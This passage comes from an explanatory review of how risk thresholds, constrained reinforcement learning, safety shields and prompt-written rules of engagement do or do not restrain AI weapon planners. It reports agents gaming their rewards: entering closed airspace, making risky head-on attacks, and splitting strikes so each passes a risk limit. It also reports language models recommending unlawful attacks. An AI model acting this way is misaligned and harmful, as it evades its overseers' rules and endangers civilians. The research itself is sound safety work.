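| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

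No reasonable military authority would accept that ranking. A planner that maximized reward under a per-person limit could also increase its reward by choosing at random among targets so that no single person's risk exceeded the threshold. A designer could still use such a limit, but only alongside a limit on total expected harm.

Lee-Stronach discusses a two-step rule proposed by Patrick Hawley, in which the agent eliminates every option whose risk exceeds a threshold and then picks the best of the rest. This is the per-plan limit from constrained planning, and it gives one consistent answer as long as some option survives the first step. In Lee-Stronach's counterexample, a doctor has thirty patients and every available combination of drugs breaks some absolute rule, so the first step eliminates every option. A strike planner that can stand down avoids this problem, but its result still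 depends on what counts as one option. A plan with thirty strikes, each with an independent 1% risk, has a total risk of 26% and fails a 5% limit, but thirty plans with one strike each would all pass. A planner that decides how to divide the operation can therefore get all thirty strikes approved by submitting them as separate plans.

The same difficulty affects proposals to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists "partition sensitivity" and "threshold manipulation" among the problems with such proposals. An agent that ignored risks below 0.1% could divide a 1% risk of hitting a civilian building into twenty risks of 0.05%, one for each of twenty buildings, and ignore them all.

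Tarsney tries to derive the threshold instead of choosing it. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any loss of pleasure. If the probability that they promised is at least 50%, helping dominates watching the game. Below 50% it doesn't, because watching the game is then more likely to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken. The 50% threshold therefore follows from how the outcomes are ranked.

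This answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, but 50% is far too lax for killing. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats the result as a minimum that other arguments could make stricter. No such argument in this debate gives a figure a programmer could use for a weapon.

Tarsney proposes solving the adding-up problem by judging each choice separately and counting a single bullet that hits both skiers as two choices if the marksman could have shot them one at a time. Tarsney accepts the awkward consequence that the theory forbids the same shot if the marksman can only hit both or neither, because the shot is then a single choice.

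Tarsney then extends the problem to repeated risks. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent to save ten others, presumably a thousand people may each do so, and so may one person on a thousand occasions, or by pressing a thousand buttons at once. A master button that triggered all thousand would make at least one innocent death practically certain (about 99.996%). Tarsney thinks an absolutist should permit the thousand separate choices but prohibit pressing the master button, because that is a single choice. A person who approves a firing threshold for a whole fleet of aircraft is in the same position as someone pressing the master button. Each aircraft takes a 1% risk, but the person approving the software makes one decision and can foresee the deaths.

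Other philosophers change the account of risk or give up on the threshold. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy, which depends roughly on whether harm would be an abnormal result that called for an explanation. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, finds "insurmountable obstacles" to a threshold for killing modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and sees more promise in decision theory. Huemer would give each prohibition a large but finite weight $W$ and count a probability $p$ of breaking it as $p \times W$. This removes the paradoxes because it turns the prohibition into a penalty term, which a valuable enough mission can outweigh.

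Lee-Stronach is more optimistic about absolutism. One kind of absolutist theory provably cannot handle risk, but Lee-Stronach argues that few if any philosophers hold it, and that other absolutist theories can use a decision theory without the continuity axiom. Jackson and Smith extended their argument to moderate theories in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016).

The argument is convincing against an absolute ban on outcomes, such as "no civilian may die by mistake", because an agent can obey such a ban only by never attacking. It is less convincing against an absolute ban on attacking when the evidence falls below a given standard. An agent can always obey that rule, even if mistakes still happen and the only justification for the standard is that someone with authority chose it.

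### What the law requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I handles doubt with presumptions. Under Article 50(1), as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains, anyone whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a house, school, place of worship or similar place is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it is not.

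The United States resisted this presumption for years. The 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual* quoted both articles but denied that customary law contains any such presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's commentary series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Manual warned that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. The 2023 revision instead says, in a passage the Lieber Institute quotes, that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, calls the changes significant but confusing to implement.

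A presumption determines what happens when there is no evidence. In software, this means the classifier needs a third label, "unknown", which the rules treat as civilian. A classifier with only two labels will sometimes label people "fighter" without evidence.

The presumption doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to overturn it. If any doubt at all protected a target, almost every attack would be unlawful, which is the paralysis that Jackson and Smith describe. Another commentary in the Lieber Institute series rejects that reading as contrary to long-standing state practice. It describes the Manual's standard as acting in good faith, considering the available information, and taking feasible precautions to verify the target. The US Department of Defense added that the law does not prevent personnel from deciding "at the speed of relevance" on such good-faith assessments. A program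 cannot act in good faith, however, so its designers must either replace the standard with a numerical threshold or leave the judgement to a person.

### Who sets the threshold, and who looks again

The perception system of Arkin's governor gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a numerical certainty $\lambda$. Each class has a mission-specific threshold $\tau$, set before the mission begins. The governor may consider an attack only if $\lambda$ reaches $\tau$.

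This leaves the choice of $\tau$ to whoever prepares the mission. The reward cannot change the threshold once the aircraft is flying, but a commander who badly wants a target could lower it beforehand and so make the trade-off during planning. A legal authority could prevent this by setting a minimum certainty in law, which commanders could raise but not lower in their orders. The authority would also need to know how many strikes the force expects to make, because a threshold that looks strict for one attack may imply several civilian deaths a month.

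A threshold also gives a reward-maximizing agent a reason to stop gathering information as soon as it is allowed to attack. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance that the target is a civilian, and the agent earns 70 points for any attack it carries out. If its estimate is 10%, it is not allowed to attack yet, so it has a reason to look again. A perfect second look would let it attack 90% of the time, for an expected 63 points. If its estimate is 4%, it can attack at once for 70 points, while a perfect second look would make it call off 4% of its attacks and reduce the expected reward to 67.2 points.

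The law closes this loophole with a separate duty. Under Article 57, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, even when the evidence already seems good enough. Philosophers have struggled to derive such a duty from absolute prohibitions alone. Lee-Stronach discusses an argument by Holly Smith that moral theories built on duties cannot, on their own principles, require people to gather information before acting. A designer can make verification a separate rule, as the treaty does, for example by blocking any attack until every feasible check is done.

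More checks help only if their errors are independent. Take a target with a 10% chance of being a civilian and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. If the sensor indicates a fighter, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and a second, independent reading with the same accuracy and result reduces it to about 0.14%. A second picture from the same camera at the same angle would probably repeat any mistake in the first and add almost no information. The agent must also combine all its readings. If it could fire based only on the reading that most favoured an attack, looking again would make a wrongful attack more likely.

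### When the certainty is wrong

A threshold works as intended only if the sensor is *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the targets it labels with 95% certainty are labeled correctly. Calibration depends on where the force uses the sensor, so a classifier that is right about 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians can be calibrated in one place and not in another.

| Where the agent looks | Fighters labelled "fighter" | Civilians labelled "fighter" | Share of "fighter" labels that are wrong |
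|---|---|---|---|
| Camp with 500 fighters and 500 civilians | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| Market with 10 fighters and 990 civilians | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |

If engineers calibrated the classifier in places like the camp, it will still report 99% certainty in the market. A 95% threshold would then permit attacks on as many civilians as fighters, even though neither the classifier's accuracy nor the rule has changed. The agent could correct for this if it knew the proportion of fighters in each place, but patrols are often sent partly to find that out.

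Deception is worse than accidental error because the enemy can choose which mistakes the classifier makes. Fighters who learn which features the classifier relies on can hide them, or make a civilian building resemble a barracks to provoke an attack that discredits the attacker. An error rate measured before the enemy adapts is not an upper bound on the rate afterwards. A designer can have the agent treat a target as unknown when its readings look unlike anything in the test data, but this check will miss a disguise whose readings resemble that data.

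*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's account of a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, shows that sources can agree and still be wrong. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in ground combat, because a machine calculates probabilities and cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. His own case supports a narrower conclusion, since an experienced human made the mistake when every input agreed. Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the feeds might have changed the outcome. Nobody had any doubt that day, so sending doubtful cases to a person would not have helped.

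## What happened when the methods were compared on planning air strikes?

The three-plan example gave the risk of each plan, but a real planner has to estimate that risk from trials. Bagci and colleagues compared seven training methods on this task in Command: Modern Operations, a wargame that simulates each engagement using a public database of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

### Six choices and three limits

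In each mission, crewed strike aircraft wait 227 to 309 kilometres from their targets, behind a belt of air-defence sites. A second crewed group, the suppression flight, can attack those sites with missiles that home in on radar. Every corridor to the target has a bend, where the strike aircraft either press on or turn back. The planner makes six choices before the mission starts:

| Choice | Options |
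|---|---|
| When the suppression flight attacks | First, at the same time as the strike, or not at all |
| Corridor for the strike aircraft | 12 |
| Corridor for the suppression flight | 12 |
| Weapons | Close-in or long-range |
| Decoys ahead of the strike aircraft | Yes or no |
| Largest share of defence sites that may survive if the attack is to go ahead | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% |

That makes 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 8,640 plans. In 2,304 of them, the planner sends no suppression flight but requires at least some defence sites to be destroyed before the strike aircraft launch. Since nobody attacks the sites, the aircraft never launch, and all these plans amount to standing down.

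The reward for a mission is

$$R = 0.40S + 0.35V - 0.10E - 0.08\min(U/u^*, 1) - 0.05F + 0.02T$$

Here $S$ is the share of the target value destroyed and $V$ is the share of crewed aircraft that survive. The smaller terms cover time spent within range of live defences ($E$), expendable aircraft lost ($U$, relative to an allowance $u^*$), fuel used ($F$) and releasing weapons on time ($T$). Standing down scores about 0.34, nearly all of it for survival, compared with about 0.7 for a successful strike.

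These weights already penalize the loss of aircraft. Four of the five scenarios have six crewed aircraft, so losing one lowers the score by 0.35/6, or about 0.058. Destroying another 15% of the target value offsets that reduction.

The separate cost records whether a mission broke any of three limits:

- At least 90% of the crewed aircraft must survive. With four or six aircraft, a single loss breaks this limit.
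- Every surviving crewed aircraft must return with at least 15% of its fuel.
- No crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace.

Only the last is a rule of engagement. The other two protect the attacker's own force. The researchers capped the violation rate at 5%. Some learners had to stay within that limit on average, and one had to stay within it in every scenario.

The five scenarios use real terrain and fictional sides:

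| Scenario | Strike aircraft | Main target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Pan | 4 F-15E | Aircraft shelters | Older missile systems around the air base |
| Basin Ridge | 4 F-16CM | A long-range air-defence battalion | Even the long-range weapons need a release point inside the target's own missile range |
| Narrow Sea | 4 Typhoon | A coastal command bunker | A frigate to one side, and closed airspace across two corridors |
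| North Fell | 4 F/A-18E | Command bunkers | A border that closes four corridors |
| Long Reach | 2 B-2A | Buried ammunition stores | Uncertainty about where one missile site is |

### The seven learners

All seven learners used the same kind of neural network and the same simulator. They differed in how they handled the limits:

- The *unconstrained learner* (PPO, a widely used training algorithm) maximized the reward and ignored the cost.
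- The *adaptive-penalty learner* (PPO-Lagrangian) raised or lowered a Lagrange multiplier to bring the average violation rate to 5%.
- The *masked adaptive-penalty learner* did the same, but with a mask on strike corridors that cross closed airspace.
- CPO checked the average limit at every update.
- FOCOPS calculated the best nearby policy for the same average limit and then trained the network toward it.
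- ASCPO limited an upper bound on the cost instead of its average.
- The *certified-set learner* (HardNet-PPO), which the researchers designed, could choose only plans that had passed a risk check.

Bagci and colleagues trained each learner three times, using a different random seed and 8,000 missions each time. They then tested every trained planner on 200 new random variations of each scenario, with the defences and targets in slightly different places, for a total of 3,000 test missions per learner. They ran the test once with the most probable plan, which is the one the planner recommends, and once with plans drawn at random from the policy, which a decision-support tool might offer as alternatives.

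Ten violations in 200 missions give an estimated rate of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5%, a planner can have at most four violations in those 200 missions.

### How the certified-set learner works

The method combines a mask with a learned estimate of risk:

1. Software removes every plan whose strike corridor crosses closed airspace.
2. Five small neural networks, each trained on a different resample of the missions flown so far, predict the chance that a plan will break a limit. A plan enters the *certified set* only if even the highest of the five predictions is at most 5%. Standing down is always in the set.
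3. A network layer called HardNet masks every plan outside the set, and the ordinary PPO algorithm trains the policy on the remaining plans.
4. For the first 6,000 missions, the learner may also try plans outside the certified set, though never a masked corridor. It may do so in a scenario only while violations there stay below 5% of missions, so one violation stops these trials for about 20 missions.
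5. The last 2,000 missions check the predictions. The five networks stop learning, and the software gives each scenario the highest risk threshold at which the missions flown pass the 95% confidence test. If no threshold passes, only standing down remains.

The last step made a difference in Salt Pan. In one training run there, 21 of the 400 checking missions broke a limit, and the software lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.3%. In the test that followed, the recommended plan broke a limit in five of 200 missions, and the sampled plans did so in one.

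"Certified" means that a plan passed this screen, which Bagci and colleagues say is not a formal guarantee. The predictions can be wrong, and the certified set includes plans with a 3% risk.

The screen does not use mission value, so a higher value cannot admit a rejected plan. Mission value can still matter indirectly, because step 5 checks only the plans that the policy chose to fly. If a commander doubled the value of one target and the designers retrained only the policy, the policy might switch to an admitted plan that no checking mission had tried. The researchers set the reward weights in advance and never varied them, so they did not test this directly.

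### A rule missing from the reward

| Learner | Mean reward | Attack called off | Violations, recommended plan | Violations, sampled plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.686 | 0% | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| Adaptive penalty | 0.581 | 27% | 12 | 174 |
| Adaptive penalty with mask | 0.570 | 20% | 203 | 237 |
| CPO | 0.497 | 55% | 50 | 153 |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 47% | 12 | 87 |
| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95% | 25 | 540 |
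| Certified set | 0.574 | 26% | 16 | 19 |

The violations are out of 3,000 missions, and the reward and the share of attacks called off are for the recommended plan.

The unconstrained learner broke a limit in 1,325 missions, or 44% of its total. In 1,000 of them it entered closed airspace, including every North Fell mission in all three runs and every Narrow Sea mission in two runs. It gained very little by doing so. In North Fell, it earned 0.692 to 0.704 by taking the corridor across the border, while the certified-set learner earned 0.658 to 0.669 in the open corridor. In Narrow Sea the difference was about 0.02.

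The reward had no term for closed airspace, so this result doesn't show that penalties fail. The study also didn't include a learner with a fixed penalty. By the exchange-rate formula, a penalty of 0.05 per breach would have made the open corridor the better plan in both scenarios, since the risk of a breach was 1 on one route and 0 on the other. That penalty is smaller than the amount already deducted from the reward for losing one of six aircraft. A fixed penalty would probably have done well on these missions, but it would have needed to be larger if a later user had raised the value of the targets.

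The remaining 325 violations were losses of aircraft, and 192 of them came from a single run in Basin Ridge. In that run, the learner sent the strike aircraft down the leftmost lane at high altitude and earned a reward of 0.539. In the other two Basin Ridge runs, it sent them down the same lane at low level, without a suppression flight, and earned 0.705 and 0.709 with no violations. The high-altitude plan had both a lower reward and more violations, so the learner had failed to find the better plan, and a larger penalty for losing aircraft might not have helped.

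### Averages that hid a bad scenario

Four learners aimed at an average rate of 5%. These were CPO, FOCOPS and the two learners with adaptive penalties. With three runs per learner and five scenarios per run, there were 60 cases, and the estimated rate for the recommended plan was within 5% in 56 of them.

Two of the four exceptions met the 5% requirement on average but exceeded 5% more than threefold in one place. One CPO planner broke a limit in 34 of 200 missions in Salt Pan (17%) and in none elsewhere, for an overall rate of 3.4%. One masked adaptive-penalty planner did so in 39 of 200 missions in Basin Ridge (19.5%) and in none elsewhere, for an overall rate of 3.9%. The overall rate would mislead a commander about to fly a mission in the place where all the violations occurred.

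The other two exceptions are less instructive. A second CPO planner had 12 violations in 200 missions, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%. A second masked planner had 153 violations in Basin Ridge, but its training had never reached the budget.

Sampled plans were worse. The adaptive-penalty learner's violations rose from 12 to 174, and in one run its sampled plans entered closed airspace in 58 of 200 North Fell missions. An average limit allows a policy to keep some risky plans in its mixture, but unfinished training explains at least part of the increase. At the end of every run, the multiplier was still rising and the policies were still trying many different plans. With more missions, the number of violations might well have fallen.

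### What the mask did

The masked learner never entered closed airspace in its 6,000 test missions. The adaptive-penalty learner, which had no mask, entered it in 76 of its 3,000 sampled missions. The mask covered only the strike aircraft, because the suppression flight's path depends on how the mission unfolds, but no suppression flight entered closed airspace either.

Sampled plans had 98 violations of the other limits without the mask and 237 with it. Most were aircraft lost in Basin Ridge, a scenario with no closed airspace, so the mask blocked nothing there. The mask could have had an indirect effect, since one network learned all five scenarios, but the difference may also be luck, as there were only three training runs with the mask and three without.

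Comparing planned routes with a map was enough to check the study's only rule of engagement. The learned risk model was useful for the limits that nobody could check before takeoff.

### The certified-set learner's record

The certified-set learner broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions with its recommended plans and in 19 of 3,000 with sampled ones. It was the only learner whose estimated violation rate was no higher than 5% in every scenario and every run with both kinds of plan. In 27 of the 30 tests, the rate was below 5% with 95% confidence. The other three tests each had five or six violations in 200 missions and were inconclusive at that confidence level.

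The certified-set learner's advantage depends on how a staff would use the tool. When only the first recommendation was considered, the adaptive-penalty learner did equally well, with 12 violations and practically the same reward. The certified-set learner does better when the tool also offers alternatives, because it screens every plan it can generate, including the improbable ones.

The certified-set learner also broke limits least often during training, at 317 to 332 times per run, compared with at least 533 for any other constrained learner and up to 4,332 for the unconstrained one. This would matter a great deal if training used real aircraft, but in a simulator nobody is hurt, and the restraint turned out to be a disadvantage.

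### Why the learners stood down

Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea each have a plan that destroys most of the target and broke no limit in 200 test missions. The unconstrained learner found such a plan in three of six attempts (two scenarios, three runs each). Leaving out ASCPO, which barely learned anything, the five constrained learners made 30 attempts:

| Outcome in Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea | Attempts |
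|---|---|
| Attacked effectively with no violations | 3 |
| Attacked and broke limits too often | 2 |
| Attacked and destroyed almost nothing | 2 |
| Did not attack | 23 |

In the other three scenarios the same learners attacked in 42 of 45 cases.

In the Basin Ridge scenario, the safe plan released glide bombs from the leftmost lane at low level, without a suppression flight. Two neighbouring plans, which used other lanes at low level, lost aircraft in 39 and 153 of 200 missions. A learner that starts with random attempts will therefore mostly fail before it finds the safe plan. The unconstrained learner went through such a phase, in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke a limit.

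The certified-set learner was allowed violations in 5% of its 1,200 exploratory missions in each scenario, or about 60. In Basin Ridge, it broke a limit in 55 of its 58 attacks in one run and 54 of its 64 in another. In both runs it failed to collect the 59 clean trials needed to show that a plan was safe enough, and it ended up standing down. In the third run, with the same algorithm and allowance, its early attempts happened to land near the good plan. It attacked 301 times with 46 violations, learned which plan was safe, and then flew 397 attacks in the checking phase without a violation.

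Bagci and colleagues only suggest that something similar happened to the learners with an average limit. Early losses push the multiplier up, and standing down is always available, causes no violations and makes up more than a quarter of all plans. They propose more training missions, or trials aimed at plans whose risk is still uncertain. A designer working in a simulator could also allow more violations during training and keep the strict screen for the finished planner, though they didn't test this.

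### Reading a violation rate

ASCPO's recommended plans broke a limit in 0.8% of missions, close to the certified-set learner's 0.5%, but ASCPO called off 95% of its attacks. Calling off every attack would have beaten both methods, with no violations and a reward of 0.34.

Two planners can have the same violation rate and call off the same share of attacks, yet differ widely in how much of the target value they destroy. In one Narrow Sea run, the certified-set learner attacked in all 200 missions, broke no limit and destroyed no target, because it fired its long-range missiles from a safe corridor without sending the suppression flight. The unconstrained learner used the same corridor and missiles but sent the suppression flight at the same time, and it destroyed 87% of the target value, also without a violation.

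Calling off an attack is not always safe. Of the 1,695 test missions in which the strike aircraft launched but never passed the bend, 386 broke a limit because crewed aircraft still had to fly toward the defences. No limits were broken in the 14,567 missions in which the strike aircraft never launched.

More simulation can help when a planner stood down because it ran out of trials, but not when the mission had no acceptable plan.

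### Civilians and unfamiliar places

Neither the reward nor the three limits account for civilians, so a planner trained this way would rate a strike on an ammunition store the same whether the store stood in a desert or beside a school. The study provides no evidence about proportionality or precautions, because assessing them would require an estimate of civilian harm, which the simulator did not have to supply.

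The planners also adapted very little to the details of a mission. In 72 of 105 tests they returned the same plan for all 200 draws, and none of the recommended plans that led to an attack used the decoys. They had mostly learned one plan per scenario, and every test took place in a scenario they had trained on. The certified-set learner has a separate risk threshold for each of the five scenarios and would have none for a new one. Checking a plan in a new scenario would be quick, since simulating 400 attacks at three or four seconds each takes less than half an hour, but the check would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of the enemy.

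The comparison also used only three training runs per learner. These are enough to show that an average limit can hide a bad scenario, but too few to estimate reliably how often that happens.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Agents that fly fighters in close combat have also exploited the absence of certain rules from their score. In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s. An agent scored by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its aircraft's nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away, and damage mounted faster at closer range.

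The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DeMay, White and colleagues, who ran the event at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), credit the winner's "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks" in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). It made quick kills at the merge, the moment when two fighters meet. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots in training are normally not allowed to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. Besides risking a collision, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage.

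The runner-up's design shows how such tactics arise. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which switched among three trained policies. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Only the first policy was penalized for coming too close, and only when it was chasing from behind.

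Flying too low also carried a penalty of up to 4 points per step for the part of the agent that chose among the policies. That part gained up to 5 points per step for having the opponent in its sights, so a good shot just above the 1,000-foot floor still gained more points than it lost. Going below the floor lost the match and ended all further reward. In 300 evaluation matches, the version that Pope and colleagues entered in the final never lost that way.

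These agents broke no rule they had been given. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards designed to guide an agent often encourage behaviour against the spirit of the game. They also note that the agents had perfect information about the other aircraft. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek called the simulation a "limited environment".

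### Training rules on the X-62A

In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force tested such agents by putting them in control of a real jet, the X-62A, against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA (2024) called these tests the first of their kind. Training rules now mattered because both aircraft had people on board. Aircrew must follow the Air Force's manual for air-to-air training, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022).

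The engineers imposed rules in several places, including training. According to The Washington Times (2024), the simulator agent of 2020 had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe and that the team added them before the live flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from rewards and corrections in billions of simulated runs.

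Another was the software framework that connected the agents to the jet. Johns Hopkins APL built it and used it to implement training rules and safety protocols. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips" that kept the aircraft within permitted flight conditions, helped prevent collisions and restricted the use of weapons. Finally, safety pilots on board could switch the agent off.

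The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, a jet covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. The War Zone quotes a speaker in DARPA's video as saying that there were no violations of the training rules during the test campaign.

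That is a good record for the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the agents had learned the rules thoroughly or kept proposing violations that the software stopped. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to move the agents to an aircraft with other safeguards. Counting how often the safety trips intervened would help to show which happened.

Two studies of a separate geofence filter on the same aircraft leave a similar gap, because neither tested the filter with a learned controller in real flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. When Singletary and colleagues flew their Guardrails filter on the real jet, a human pilot supplied the commands.

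## Do written rules bind a planner built on a language model?

A planner built on a large language model can accept a rule written as an ordinary sentence, unlike the agents that flew the X-62A. Armed forces are already trying such planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the US programme Thunderforge uses language models to draft courses of action for two regional commands.

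### A sentence in the prompt

A language model writes a plan one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and software draws a token. The probability of a whole plan is the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

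A designer can write the rules of engagement into the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it starts. Alternatively, software can look up the rules that seem relevant and add only those, which is called *retrieval*. Either way the rule changes the scores, and it may make forbidden plans very unlikely. But softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the rule removes no plan. (Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which does make some plans impossible. They discard them for being unlikely, not for being forbidden, and a different prompt can bring them back.)

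A written rule also differs from a fixed penalty. With a penalty of $K$, a designer can calculate how much extra reward will lead the agent to accept a given risk. A prompt expresses both the rule and the importance of the mission in words, and nobody has a formula for how a model will weigh "never enter the closed area" against "this target could end the war". Researchers could still test whether the rule acts as a hard constraint by rewriting the prompt to make the target more important and counting the plans that enter the area. None of the military studies discussed below reports such a test.

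A designer needs software outside the model to remove a plan from the planner's options. If that software accepts only commands from a fixed list that has no command to fire, the planner cannot order a shot, whatever it writes. Such a list is an action mask, and a separate program that checks each proposed command works like a shield or a governor.

In experiments with civilian agents, written rules reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in more than 98% of threat episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. A rule helps less when the model lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put an organization's rules in the prompt but withheld facts about the entities involved, and violations fell only from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases.

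Other text in the prompt can also weaken a rule. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), adding a single correct precedent raised one small model's violations from 84 to 813 in 1,536 episodes. The effect was smaller in other models, and a countermeasure brought the small model to full compliance. Even so, a planner that keeps records of past missions would constantly add precedents to its own prompt.

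### Ten commands at a checkpoint

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues had language models direct drones and ground robots at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. They wrote ten rules of engagement, ten rules on workflow and ten on what each machine may do. The rules of engagement ban lethal force without confirmed hostile intent, require the planner to identify strangers before escalating, and restrict it to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. Every rule has a priority, from medium to critical.

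The system handles a command in five steps:

1. Software compares the wording of the command with each rule and picks the three closest matches.
2. It puts these three rules, the command and the state of each machine into a prompt.
3. The model returns a list of devices and commands in a fixed format.
4. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a judge and decides whether the plan complies.
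5. Software sends approved commands to the machines, and the judge then compares the result with their position reports.

The first step can leave out the rule that matters because it matches rules by wording rather than priority. For an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the three matches are the inspection workflow, the rule on identifying occupants and the rule on restricted zones, but not the critical rule on lethal force. Under another critical rule, operators' instructions cannot override the rules of engagement. That rule shares no words with "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", the command used to test whether an operator can override them. Thirty short rules would fit easily into one prompt, so a designer could include all the critical ones every time.

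Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to four small open models. Gemma-2B succeeded at all ten. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded at 80% by the judge's scoring and 70% by a stricter score that required every rule to hold. In the policy category, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0% and the other three models scored 100%. If each model received each command once, the published percentages are consistent only if this category contained a single command. They report success rates but do not count violations separately.

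When a model followed the order to send everything to the east gate and left other gates unguarded, the strict scoring counted the mission as a failure, but the judge could still accept it if the overall monitoring goals were met. The judge's assessment covers both the mission's intent and the rules, so success on one can offset failure on the other, much as in a reward with a penalty term.

Every test used both the retrieved rules and the judge, so the results cannot show how much each contributed or how the models would have behaved without them.

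### How often models recommend unlawful attacks

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymized scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The model plays a commander and drafts a course of action, with no software to enforce the laws of war. In the sample scenario, rebels hold a building that would collapse onto a crowded maternity hospital, and the prompt asks for a plan that takes proportionality into account.

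Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to each answer and decided by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the recommendation was lawful.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Applicable legal limits named | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
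| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27%. The three smallest models often authorized strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. Compressing these models to run on weaker hardware made them comply less. At 4-bit precision, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The checkpoint models also ran at 4-bit precision.

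Models that named more of the applicable limits also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a limit. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since a stronger model would do better on both measures. A second experiment gives the conclusion some support, as average compliance among five of the models rose by 3.8 percentage points when they reasoned explicitly before answering.

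Stating a limit does not ensure that the plan complies with it. In the hospital scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 cited distinction and proportionality when it forbade its tanks to fire explosive shells at the rebels' building, but it also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that vehicles were in the courtyard next to the hospital, where an explosion could kill the people the plan was supposed to protect.

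In each simulation of Drinkall's Red Lines benchmark, one model plays all six nations in a 14-turn air war. On every turn, each nation picks up to three actions from a menu of 30, five of which are strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Choosing any of the five counts as a breach, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge.

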